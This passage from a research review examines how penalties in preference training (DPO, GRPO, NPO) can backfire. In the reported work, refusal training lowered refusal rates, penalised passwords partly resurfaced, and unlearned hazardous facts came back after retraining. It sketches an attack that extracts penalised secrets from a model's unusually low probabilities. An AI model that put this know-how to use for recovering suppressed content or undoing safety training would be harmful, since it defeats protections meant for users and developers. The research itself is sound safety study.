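The penalty may fail to suppress the rejected response even when the CHES score is low. The rejected response's probability is more likely to rise when the chosen response is longer, and such pairs tend to have low CHES scores. A developer worried about the rejected response itself becoming more likely should therefore also compare ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ with ‖H_r‖².

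### Training a model to refuse and getting fewer refusals

Displacement can change a model's behavior as well as the probabilities of particular texts. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to a response that complied. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model picked the better one. The researchers then trained the models with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

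On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because refusing was the only goal of the training.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the penalised outputs were refusals. Penalising them made refusals in general less likely, including the ones the developer had chosen, and the probability went to compliant responses. Pairs of two compliant responses also contributed to the drop in refusals. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant responses, refusal rates dropped as they had on the full data. When they instead used human-labelled responses from a range of models, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal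 rates did not drop. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores also prevented the drop.

Harmful answers as a class became more common, which is the outcome a developer cares about most. But the refusal rates do not measure whether any particular harmful response that training had penalised became more likely.

### The same problem in GRPO

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that GRPO has a similar problem, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. The correct answers gain very little likelihood, or even lose some. This happens even though the model writes the answers itself, so it is less likely to be penalised for text to which it assigns very low probability.

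In one experiment, researchers had three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters write eight answers to each of a set of maths questions, and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model to its original weights, made one GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-likelihood of the correct answers. They then repeated the update without the penalties on wrong answers. Both updates started from the same model and used the same answers, so the comparison isolates the penalties' effect well.

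Without penalties, the likelihood of correct answers usually rose more, and for many questions several times more. With penalties, the correct answers to a significant share of questions became less likely on DeepSeek-1.5B. On Qwen-Math-1.5B, however, the correct answers to some questions gained more with penalties than without them. After full training, Qwen-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% on five maths benchmarks with ordinary GRPO, which includes the penalties, and 39.8% with training on positives only. This is a single comparison with a small gap, so it is not conclusive, but it suggests that a fall in the likelihood of some correct answers need not make the model worse overall.

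The questions with the smallest gains had wrong answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. In one nearly right answer, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, so it answered 8 instead of 9. Many of the tokens whose penalties did the most damage to the correct answers, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", came from correct steps.

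In the theory of Deng and colleagues, the harm that penalising one token of a wrong answer does to the correct answers is a sum over the correct answers' tokens. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' hidden embeddings by the similarity of their prediction errors. A prediction error is a vector with 1 for the token that appears and 0 for all others, minus the model's probabilities. Penalising nearly correct answers does much harm because, as in DPO pairs, shared wording makes both similarities large and positive.

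The errors are larger when the model gives the token a low probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens and the same token appears in a right answer and a wrong one. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the error is (0.1, −0.1) in both answers, and the inner product of the two errors is 0.02. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the error is (0.9, −0.9) and the inner product is 1.62, which is 81 times as large. Penalizing a shared token therefore harms the right answer much less when the model is confident in that token.

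GRPO's scaling also concentrates the penalty on rare mistakes. If seven of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, which is equal in size to the seven positive weights combined. If the wrong answer is nearly right, its penalty can cancel most of what the correct answers would have gained.

### Collapse over many updates

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that studies of individual updates do not capture how a model changes over a whole training run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) took a longer view in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, which followed search agents (models that look up information before answering) through GRPO training. They trained four versions, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. All four collapsed within 300 steps, with rewards dropping to zero.

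In the run described in detail, the likelihood of correct answers at first stayed flat while rewards rose. Between about steps 60 and 120 it declined steadily while rewards kept improving, so monitoring the reward alone would not have revealed the problem. After step 120 the likelihood fell sharply, the gradients exploded and training broke down. Single-update tests on a 3-billion-parameter model fit this pattern. One GRPO update, applied to the model as it was at steps 120 to 140, lowered the likelihood of the correct answers for more than half of the questions tested.

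Search agents meet both conditions for harmful penalties. By training step 140, about 60% of the first searches in wrong answers retrieved the same documents as a correct answer, yet GRPO penalised these searches along with the rest of the answer. The model also assigns lower probabilities to its own words when they follow retrieved documents, which it did not generate. As correct tokens lose probability, their prediction errors grow, so each later penalty does more damage, a cycle that Deng and colleagues call a "death spiral".

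They prevented the collapse by adding a loss term that resists any fall in the likelihood of answers with average or better rewards. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because such a term also limits how much the model can change overall. Other researchers have attributed the collapse to small differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model on them.

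In these runs, the model's predictions became more and more spread out until it wrote random, nonsensical tokens. The squeezing effect alone would not predict this, because it should concentrate probability on the tokens that were already most likely, as in Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments. One likely reason for the spread is that GRPO kept penalising good first searches, which had high probability at the start, and penalising a high-probability output makes its alternatives more likely.

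## Testing whether penalised text can come back under another prompt

The DPO and GRPO experiments tracked outputs on the same prompts used in training. Roger's password experiment tested whether a model can learn a text purely from penalties and then produce it under a different prompt.

Roger used random passwords as the penalised texts, because the model could know them only from the penalties. It might have learned an insult or a fact in pretraining, the initial training on a large collection of documents. Each password consists of 16 tokens from an alphabet of 26, which allows about 4 × 10²² passwords, so a model that has never trained on a particular password can only guess it by chance.

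### The procedure

Roger generated 2,560 passwords to penalise and included each one in the training data 60 times. The prompt is a prefix, either "regular" or "reverse". Training penalises all 2,560 passwords after "regular" and later teaches the model to produce 95% of them, which Roger calls useful, after "reverse". The remaining 5% are held out, so they never appear after "reverse" in training. The experiment tests whether the model will produce them after "reverse" anyway.

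| Kind of password | Number | Training after "regular" | Training after "reverse" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful | 2,432 | Penalty in phases 2 and 3 | Next-token prediction in phase 3 |
| Held-out | 128 | Penalty in phases 2 and 3 | None |
| Random | 8,192 in phase 1, fresh ones later | Next-token prediction in phases 1 and 3, chosen response in phases 2 and 3 | None |

In phase 1, the model learns to write random passwords after "regular". Since no password repeats, it does best by giving each of the 26 tokens a probability of 1/26.

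Phase 2 uses only DPO. Each pair has a random password as the chosen response and one of the 2,560 penalised passwords as the rejected one. The frozen reference is the model from phase 1. Roger also freezes the second half of the network's layers, so only the first half is trained.

In phase 3, the model trains to predict the useful passwords after "reverse", while DPO continues to penalise all 2,560 passwords after "regular" and training on random passwords continues. The DPO loss has a weight of 1, and the other two losses have a weight of 0.2 each.

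Most runs used Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. These runs used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 100 warm-up batches followed by a cosine schedule, weight decay of 0.01 and gradient clipping. They made a single pass through the data in batches of 128, with a DPO scale β of 0.1. Roger's forum post about the experiment, *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, gives a running time of about 20 minutes on one A100 processor.

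Roger chose DPO because reinforcement learning would take much longer to make the model memorise the passwords. He expects long reinforcement learning runs to give the same result, since DPO implicitly optimises the same objective, but he did not test this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model would also almost never produce a given 16-token password on its own, so a developer would have to put the text into training, as the engineers do with the exploit in Roger's bug scenario.

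### The metric and its bias

During phase 3, Roger tracked the log-likelihood of the held-out passwords after "reverse", averaged over all their tokens. Random guessing would give log(1/26), or about −3.26. His final metric is the highest value this average reached during the phase.

Taking the maximum over training biases the metric upwards. Suppose the model has learned nothing about the held-out passwords, but its predictions fluctuate during training, so four measurements give −3.27, −3.25, −3.28 and −3.24. Their mean is −3.26, which is chance, but their maximum would look like a gain of about 2%.

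To control for this, Roger computed the same maximum for random passwords, which are subject to the same bias but which the model could not have memorised. The result was slightly below chance. This is plausible because equal probabilities are the best prediction for random strings, so any deviation from them lowers the average log-likelihood of a large enough set. The bias is therefore unlikely to explain a value well above chance.

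### A small and temporary rise

Over eight runs with different random seeds, the per-token probability of the held-out passwords rose from chance (3.85%) to an average peak of about 4.35%, a relative increase of 13% (p < 0.0003 in a t-test).

These gains multiply over 16 tokens, so a password with the average gain became about 7 times as likely as chance (1.13¹⁶ ≈ 7). Its probability rose from 2.3 × 10⁻²³ to about 1.6 × 10⁻²². A program sampling a billion passwords a second would still need about 200,000 years, on average, to write one particular held-out password.

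The gain was also small compared with what memorisation could have produced. If the model had memorised all 2,560 passwords and produced each equally often after "reverse", each password's log-likelihood would have been −7.8, about 44 points above the chance level of −52.1. The average held-out password gained about 2 points.

However, an average can hide a few large gains. If the model had fully memorised about six of the 128 held-out passwords and learned nothing about the others, the average would have been the same. Those six passwords would have appeared once in every 2,560 samples. There is no evidence that this happened, but a developer who wants to protect secrets should check the most likely secret as well as the average.

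The held-out passwords rose above chance for a while during phase 3 and then dropped again, so someone who tested only the finished model might have missed the rise.

### The conditions it needed

The effect disappeared when Roger removed the prefixes. Without them, phase 3 rewards and penalises the useful passwords after the same prompt, so the model has no cue for whether to produce or suppress a password. This experiment therefore gives no evidence that penalising text after a prompt makes that text more likely after the same prompt.

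The effect also needed the freeze in phase 2. Roger writes once in his results that he froze the first half of the network, but his method section and a figure caption give the second half. The second half also fits his reason for freezing, which was to make sure that other contexts could recover the memorised passwords. If the last layers store a password, they may store it simply as a set of low scores, which a different prompt can't easily reverse. If the early layers store it, the later layers can still learn to use it in different ways. Developers seldom freeze half a network when they penalise outputs, so the result is harder to apply to ordinary training.

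Finally, the held-out passwords had to make up less than 25% of the penalised ones, and even then the effect did not appear in every Pythia model. The limit probably exists because treating all penalised passwords alike adds more loss as the held-out share grows. In phase 3, the model could learn to produce every penalised password after "reverse", or only the ones that appeared in that phase. If it learns to produce all of them, it gives some probability to the held-out ones, which never appear there. If their share is h, this adds −log(1 − h) to the loss for each password, which is 0.05 at a share of 5%, 0.29 at 25% and 0.69 at 50%. Even a small share adds some loss, which may be why further training removed the effect.

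### How a penalty can store a text

After phase 1, every password has the same log-likelihood of about −52. In phase 2, the model has to make 2,560 passwords much less likely while keeping other random passwords as likely as before. Random passwords have no tone or vocabulary that the model could learn to avoid, as it could with malicious replies, so it can single out the penalised ones only by their particular tokens.

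A language model scores each token before that token appears. To give the fifth token of a password an unusually low score, it has to work out from the first four which token would come next. It would need the same information to recite the password, but would use it to raise the token's score instead of lowering it.

The model doesn't have to store the entire password this way. The DPO loss depends on the log-likelihood of the whole text, so making one token extremely unlikely would be enough if the earlier tokens identify the password. Three or four tokens are usually enough to identify it, because 26 tokens allow 17,576 three-token openings and there are only 2,560 penalised passwords. But the gradient acts on all 16 tokens, so the model probably stores more than this minimum.

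Roger illustrates how such a memory could come back with a small circuit that multiplies two numbers. One is a memory of which token comes next in a penalised password. The other is a switch that depends on the prompt:

logit of the memorised token = switch × memory

Suppose the other 25 tokens have a logit of 0 and the memory has a strength of 3. The switch then has these effects:

| Situation | Switch | Logit | Probability of the memorised token |
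| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After "regular" | −1 | −3 | 0.2% |
| Password the model has not memorised | Any | 0 | 3.8% |
| After "reverse" | +1 | +3 | 45% |

The penalty creates the memory, but nothing in phase 2 trains the model to treat "reverse" differently from "regular". If the switch is still −1 after both prefixes when phase 3 begins, training on a useful password after "reverse" can raise the password's probability either by raising the switch or by weakening the memory. The derivative of the token's log-probability is about 3 with respect to the switch and about −1 with respect to the memory, so the switch gets the stronger push. Training on any of the 2,432 useful passwords also pushes on the same switch, but only on that password's own memory. The continued penalties after "regular" keep the memories strong.

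The switch therefore turns positive after "reverse". It also multiplies the memories of the held-out passwords, so the model starts producing passwords it has only been trained to avoid.

From then on, a penalty directly increases the text's probability under the other prompt. If another penalty after "regular" strengthens the memory from 3 to 4, the token's probability after "regular" falls from 0.2% to 0.07%, but its probability after "reverse" rises from 45% to 69%. In the one-step rule's terms, the gradients after the two prompts have a negative inner product. A developer who measured the probability only after "regular" would see an improvement.

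### Doubts about the switch

Held-out passwords come back as strongly as useful ones in the toy circuit, but they hardly came back in the experiment. Their per-token probability of 4.35% corresponds to a logit of 0.13, far below the 3 in the example. When a reader of the forum post asked what mechanism the real network uses, Roger cited this difference as a reason not to bet on one as precise as the toy circuit's.

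He thinks the network does have something that acts like the circuit's +1 or −1, because the prefixes "regular" and "reverse" are different tokens with different internal representations. But he thinks the multiplication probably does not exist in that form. He finds it natural that training would produce such a mechanism for the useful passwords, but strange that the effect extends slightly to the held-out ones. He tentatively suggests "leakage" to adjacent dimensions. If the network stores useful and held-out passwords in slightly overlapping ways, training it to produce the useful ones would also make the held-out ones a little more likely.

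Leakage would explain the small effect better than a shared switch does. If leakage is the cause, developers should expect the amount of returning text to depend on how similarly the model stores different penalised texts, and a single change of prompt would not release all of them at once. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. For examining the network's internals, Roger suggested using passwords of one or two tokens and a much larger alphabet, although he was not sure that the effect would persist with this change.

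### What released the passwords

The experiment gives strong evidence that the penalties stored information about the held-out passwords in the model. The passwords were random, so the model could have learned about them only from the penalised examples, not from pretraining or the useful passwords. General habits that the model learned after "reverse", such as favouring certain tokens, would have helped other random passwords just as much, but those passwords stayed slightly below chance.

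The evidence that a penalty alone makes a text come back is much weaker. The held-out passwords rose above chance in phase 3, while the model was being trained to produce 2,432 other penalised passwords. The penalties had stored the held-out passwords in the model, and training it to produce the others made it more likely to produce these too. One reader of the forum post described the result this way, and Roger agreed that his method resembled earlier work on implicit meta-learning, in which models learn from some documents how to use others.

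Another reader suggested that such a model learns "these are the things to avoid saying" rather than just learning not to say them, which would make the whole group easier to single out. If so, the main risk comes from later training that rewards some members of the group. In Roger's programming example, penalised outputs may contain correct functions that the model has seen nowhere else, and later training on writing correct functions then rewards it for using what it learned from them. Similarly, a company might penalise a model for using several hundred exploits and later train it to list some of them for a security team. If the effect carried over to exploits, the model might also list some that the later training did not include.

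Roger also worries that when a model writes part of its own prompt, as it does during a long task, it could turn a slight difference in the user's wording into a context that brings out the stored text. The experiment used a fixed one-word prefix, so it provides no evidence about this.

### Jailbreaks and the Waluigi effect

A jailbreak usually recovers material that the model could already produce before the penalty, whereas negative knowledge is learned from the penalty itself. In the comments on Roger's post, a reader asked about a theoretical paper on how long prompts can bring out bad behaviour. Roger described the paper's model as starting with a 99% chance of being friendly and a 1% chance of being malicious, and said a long enough prompt could shift that balance. Such a model can already say bad things but is initially unlikely to, so he concluded that the paper is relevant to jailbreaks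 but not to text that a model learned from penalties.

Roger also distinguishes his experiment from the "Waluigi effect", a hypothesis that training a language model to follow a rule makes it more likely to break that rule. The hypothesis concerns behaviour learned in pretraining, such as playing a villain, which a rule may make easier to bring out, whereas the password experiment uses information that was absent from pretraining. The experiment is also a deliberately constructed worst case, so it doesn't support a general claim that forbidding something encourages it. To tell whether text comes from negative knowledge, a developer can check whether the model could already produce it from the same prompt before the penalty.

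His experiment also differs from training on reward labels. In that method, the model learns to produce bad text after a label that marks the text as bad, and may produce bad text elsewhere if it ignores the label.

### Stored content behind a suppressed output

Other studies suggest that a model can keep information while training suppresses the outputs that would reveal it. But the models in these studies had learned the content through ordinary training before any penalty, so the results are not evidence that a penalty stores new text.

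*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared GPT-2 before and after DPO against toxic text. The weights hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two versions for every parameter group. Even the vectors that promote toxic words when activated were nearly the same. Many small changes combined to help the model avoid toxic outputs, but those vectors could still produce them.

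*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested whether DPO had simply switched these vectors off. It took several models from before DPO and set the activations of their toxic neurons to the values they had after DPO. This accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the suppression therefore came from elsewhere in the network, which makes a single switch unlikely in this case too.

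*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a theoretical case for the same separation. It divides a model into a backbone, which forms the internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into outputs. Changing the decoder so that it no longer responds to a sensitive fact can hide the fact from the outputs almost completely. This doesn't remove the information from the representations, because they depend only on the backbone.

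Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models in which this separation holds by construction. He taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birth cities of fictional people, then trained the models to forget 48 of these facts while keeping the lower layers frozen, which left the facts in those layers unchanged. To do this, he combined negative preference optimisation (NPO), a version of DPO that uses only rejected responses, with ordinary training on the facts to keep. The models' answers then looked almost the same as those of models that had never learned the 48 facts.

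When Kaleem applied NPO to all the layers of Qwen3, the suppression reached the middle layers. He read predictions from those layers and found that the correct city was already less likely there than in a model that had never learned it. Training all the layers therefore doesn't necessarily leave the memory intact in earlier layers and suppress it only near the output. Roger's experiment froze half the model, which may have separated the memory from its suppression more cleanly than a developer's training normally would.

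### How a low probability can reveal a secret

A penalised text can leak through its abnormally low probabilities even if no prompt makes the model produce it. In the toy model, reading those probabilities would be far more efficient than waiting for a password to appear. After "regular" and the first three tokens of a penalised password, the memorised fourth token has a probability of 0.2%, while each alternative has about 4%. An attacker could try all 17,576 three-token openings, keep those followed by an unusually unlikely token, and extend them by appending the least likely next token at each step. Recovering all 2,560 passwords would take fewer than 50,000 model calls. This assumes that the penalty lowers the probability of every token in a password. If it lowers only one token's probability per password, the attacker learns only that token. Roger raised the possibility of such a leak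 but did not test an attack.

Kaleem measured this drop on GPT-2. A model that had never learned the facts gave the correct cities an average log-probability of −9.0, or about 1 in 8,000. The two NPO models that met his criteria for successful forgetting averaged −33 (about 1 in 200 trillion) and −36. The models with frozen lower layers averaged −28 and −46. Each unlearned model gave the lower probability in 83% to 90% of comparisons with the never-taught model.

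Part of the drop was general damage, since NPO also took 10 to 17 points off the log-probability of the matching answers for people whom no model had learned about. The answers the model was trained to forget fell by a further 8 to 10 points on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3. Comparing only with the original model would therefore overstate how much we can infer about a particular answer from its low score.

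Kaleem's test also starts from the correct answer, so it can show that a model was trained against that answer, but it doesn't directly measure how often an attacker who doesn't know the city could pick it out as the least likely of the twelve. His results come from small models and one-token facts, although he cites a similar finding on another set of synthetic facts from Yang and Yeung's *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026). They found answers about 2.8 points below the never-learned level in models that had passed a common test of their internal representations. They argue that good unlearning should restore the probabilities of a model retrained without the data, which is a stricter goal than suppressing the answer.

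Whether a larger model shows this trace depends on the data and the method. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied unlearning methods to models with 7 billion parameters and tested whether an attacker could tell the forgotten texts from similar texts the model had never seen. Attackers can ordinarily identify training texts by their unusually high likelihood. After gradient ascent on news articles, combined with ordinary training on articles to keep, the forgotten articles had such unusually low likelihood that an attacker could identify them almost perfectly. Gradient ascent alone left much less of a trace but ruined the model's performance on the articles to keep. On the Harry Potter books, most methods instead left the forgotten text too likely.

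Rejected responses from preference training can leave the same kind of trace. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) divided each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. A low ratio suggested that the response had been a rejected one in training. They scored this test by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training data. Guessing would score 0.5.

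| Training method | AUROC for rejected answers, Stack Exchange | AUROC for rejected reviews, IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| PPO | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.58 |

The ranges cover seven models, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B. An attacker can use the test to recognise a text they already have, but not to reconstruct one, and the test is too unreliable to prove that any single response was in the training data.

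PPO looks much safer here, but the comparison doesn't cover the exploit case. PPO uses the preference pairs to train a separate reward model, so the language model never trains on them directly. It trains on its own samples, including penalised ones, and Feng and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could recognise those samples.

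## Judging whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size

Roger measured his 13% rise in a model with 160 million parameters. Leading open models now have hundreds of billions, so a developer who penalises an exploit needs to know whether the effect gets stronger or disappears in larger models.

### The Pythia comparison

Roger ran the password experiment on several models from Pythia, a suite of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained them on the same public data in the same order, which makes it easier to attribute differences between the models to size.

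In *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, Roger found the effect in some of the models he tested but not in others. He compares the models in a chart of averages over five seeds, but in the text he gives a number only for Pythia-160M and doesn't name the models that showed no effect. He added Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B in an edit, also without discussing their results in the text. His written account therefore shows that the effect doesn't occur in every model, but not whether it grows or shrinks with model size.

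Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because Roger used the same learning rate for every model, whereas developers usually choose smaller ones for larger models. If a larger model showed no effect, an unsuitable learning rate might be the reason.

Roger also found that the effect occurred only when he froze half the layers, but he expects freezing to matter less in much larger networks. He gives no reason for this conjecture and did not test it. If he is right, the effect would be more relevant to ordinary training.

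The effect would have to grow a lot before a model produced a held-out password in practice. A particular password would appear about once in a million samples if its log-likelihood were −13.8, which is 38 points above chance. The average gain in Pythia-160M was about 2 points. An exploit might need a smaller gain, because most of its code may be predictable and the model would only have to recall the few tokens it could not guess.

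### Why size could push either way

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger language models memorised training data faster at every dataset size and learning rate in its experiments, memorised more of it before overfitting, and forgot less of it later. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that the amount of training text a model will reproduce grows roughly with the logarithm of the model's size.

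Both studies examined text that models learned to predict, rather than text that training penalised. But a model needs much the same information to suppress a password as to produce it, so larger models probably memorise penalised passwords faster too.

Good memorisation doesn't necessarily bring back more of the held-out passwords, because it also helps a model learn which passwords belong after "reverse". Suppose the 2,432 useful passwords appear there in random order and a model keeps a perfect record of them. After an average of one appearance each, about 895 have not yet appeared, and nothing in the record distinguishes these from the 128 held-out ones. After an average of four appearances each, only about 45 are missing, so most of the passwords that have never appeared are held-out ones. A model that memorises from a few exposures could therefore learn the exact rule early, which would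 leave less time for the held-out passwords to rise.

The toy circuit from the password experiment, in which a switch multiplies a memory, shows how these two tendencies could cancel out. Let the switch now measure how much the training on useful passwords carries over to the held-out ones. With invented values, chosen so that the first row matches the result for Pythia-160M, the per-token probability of a held-out password would be:

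| Model | Memory | Switch | Logit | Probability per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 4.4% |
| Large, with the same carry-over | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.8% |
| Large, with a more exact rule | 6 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 4.3% |

Over 16 tokens, a password would be about 9,000 times as likely as chance in the second row's case, and roughly as likely as it was in the small model in the third's. Measuring how well a larger model memorises penalised text would not be enough to predict which case occurs.

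Larger models may also tie what they learn more closely to its original context. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on text containing new facts, then asked about facts at different positions in the text. Accuracy was lower for facts that came later, and the drop was steeper in larger models. Training Llama3-8B-Instruct for 30 steps instead of 10 did not remove the drop.

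If the same holds for penalised text, a larger model would be less likely to produce it after an unfamiliar prompt. The evidence is indirect because these models learned the text by ordinary prediction. A larger model may also start with higher accuracy, so its accuracy could drop by more.

### Learning from some documents how to use others

The effect would grow with model size only if larger models more readily applied what they learn about useful passwords to held-out ones. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied a similar kind of generalisation in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

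Researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on questions and answers about famous people, with random aliases in place of the names. Separate training documents defined the aliases, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition contained one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.

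In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model only on definitions of new aliases. The model then answered questions about a new alias better if its definition had the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later documents.

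Gradient inner products may be part of the explanation. After the first stage, the gradient of a new definition was more closely aligned with the gradient of the matching questions and answers when the definition had the reliable tag, so training on such a definition would also make the right answers more likely. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not establish what causes the alignment.

Among the Pythia models, implicit meta-learning first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in Llama2-7B and in the larger models of the GPT-Neo family. On a harder set of questions about films, books and other works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it.

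Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that their test depends on facts that only larger models may have learned, so their result may not be evidence that the password effect grows with model size too. A model can't detect that a definition linking an alias to Socrates is wrong unless it has learned something about Socrates. When they removed this requirement by using numbers instead of people, they found a weak but statistically significant effect in a model with the architecture of Pythia-70M, trained from scratch. Roger's test with random passwords doesn't require outside knowledge either, and he found the effect in Pythia-160M, well below the 1-billion-parameter threshold.

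Batch size further complicates the comparison between model sizes. Implicit meta-learning weakened with larger batches and effectively disappeared when each update used almost the whole dataset, although the models also became worse at the task in general. Developers often train larger models with larger batches, which could offset some of the effect of size.

It is also unclear whether the model learned to trust one tag or to distrust the other. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did better if the definition had an entirely new tag than if it had the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on all the data in a single stage. If the model mainly learned to disregard the unreliable tag, the parallel with the passwords is weaker, because held-out passwords can return only if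 a model learns to use stored text.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets implicit meta-learning as a kind of inference, in which a model works out from its training data how reliable each source is. If larger models are better at such inferences, they should also be better at finding a rule for "reverse". But that rule could be to produce every penalised password or only the useful ones, so we can't use this interpretation to predict whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size either.

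### Recovering facts that a model has unlearned

Deeb and Roger (2024) ran the closest test on a larger model in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They trained a model to forget a set of facts, fine-tuned it on four fifths of those facts, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events. If the model got the remaining facts right more often than chance, the information must still have been in its weights.

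Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The model had learned three of the four sets of facts in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and questions about cybersecurity and biosecurity from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger first taught the model the fourth set, random birth years for invented people, by fine-tuning.

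They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on material to keep. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the model's internal activations on the facts to forget. Random incorrect answer (RIA) trains the model to predict wrong answers, so it doesn't penalise anything. The table gives the recovery rates for settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the material to keep by no more than 5%.

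| Facts | Gradient difference | RMU | RIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned in pretraining | At least 88% | At least 88% | At least 88% |
| Birth years taught by fine-tuning | Below 35% | High | Below 35% |

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It doesn't correct for guessing, which gives 25% accuracy on four-option questions. If the original model scored 65% and the unlearned one 57%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. A rate below 35% on the birth years probably means the unlearned model regained very little, since a model that had never learned them scored up to 31% after the same retraining.

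Deeb and Roger first reported that the birth years came back after all three methods. A reviewer's question led them to discover that some names appeared in the data more than once with different birth years. After they corrected this, retraining no longer recovered most of the information that gradient difference and RIA had suppressed.

The pretraining results are strong evidence that training an 8-billion-parameter model on some suppressed facts can bring back others. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a version of Zephyr-7B to which other researchers had applied RMU. In the password experiment, the same kind of training produced only a slight rise.

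The results probably differ because the models learned the content in different ways. Llama 3 had learned the facts by ordinary prediction before Deeb and Roger suppressed them, so retraining only had to undo the suppression. The passwords appeared only as penalised outputs, so models could learn them only from the penalty. The Llama 3 test therefore supports the idea that suppressed content can return in larger models, but provides no evidence that a penalty can teach them new content.

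The birth years are more like the passwords, because the model learned them late and from a small dataset. They did not return after gradient difference, which suggests that such knowledge may be easier to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, but they tested only one dataset of this kind.

They also ran a stress test similar to Roger's freeze. They froze the second half of Llama 3's layers and taught it the birth years until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze the first half instead and used gradient difference to suppress some of the birth years, which lowered accuracy on those to 35%. Retraining on part of the suppressed set quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

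Gradient difference had removed the birth years much more thoroughly without the freeze, so freezing may still matter at 8 billion parameters. This counts slightly against Roger's conjecture, but freezing wasn't the only difference, since in the stress test the model also had to keep the birth years of other invented people, and the penalty applied only to the tokens for the numbers.

The model also had to keep some birth years, so it had to learn whose to suppress instead of suppressing them all. Retraining still brought the suppressed years back. This weakens the argument that a more exact rule would protect larger models. However, Deeb and Roger warn that retraining might fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network.

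### The largest models tested

Results for penalties on the same prompt don't show a clear trend with size either. When Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost more of its refusals than Gemma-2B-IT did. But the models also differ in pretraining and earlier safety training, so size may not be the cause. In search agents, GRPO training collapsed at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

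The training method may matter as much as model size. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used gradient inner products to separate the effect of penalties from that of rewarded examples throughout training. At each checkpoint, they calculated whether the penalties were pushing the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training.

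Comparing a small model trained with NPO to a large one trained with GRPO would reveal little about size, because the effect of penalties differed between training methods. Wang and colleagues tracked whether penalties pushed a model towards its final answers. With NPO, which trains only on penalised examples, they did so throughout training in both Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. With DPO on Pythia-2.8B, penalties had no clear effect of this kind on prompts like those in the training data, but on a related set of prompts they pushed away from the final answers early in training and towards them later. In PPO and GRPO, penalties mostly worked against the push from rewarded answers. Because the study tracked the model's final answers and not the penalised texts, its results don't show whether any penalised output became more likely.

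For each way a penalised output could become more likely, the table lists the largest model tested by Yuan and colleagues, Ren and Sutherland, or Roger, and the clearest sign of a rise in likelihood or of surviving content.

| What could rise | Largest model | Result in that model | Clearest sign of a rise or survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
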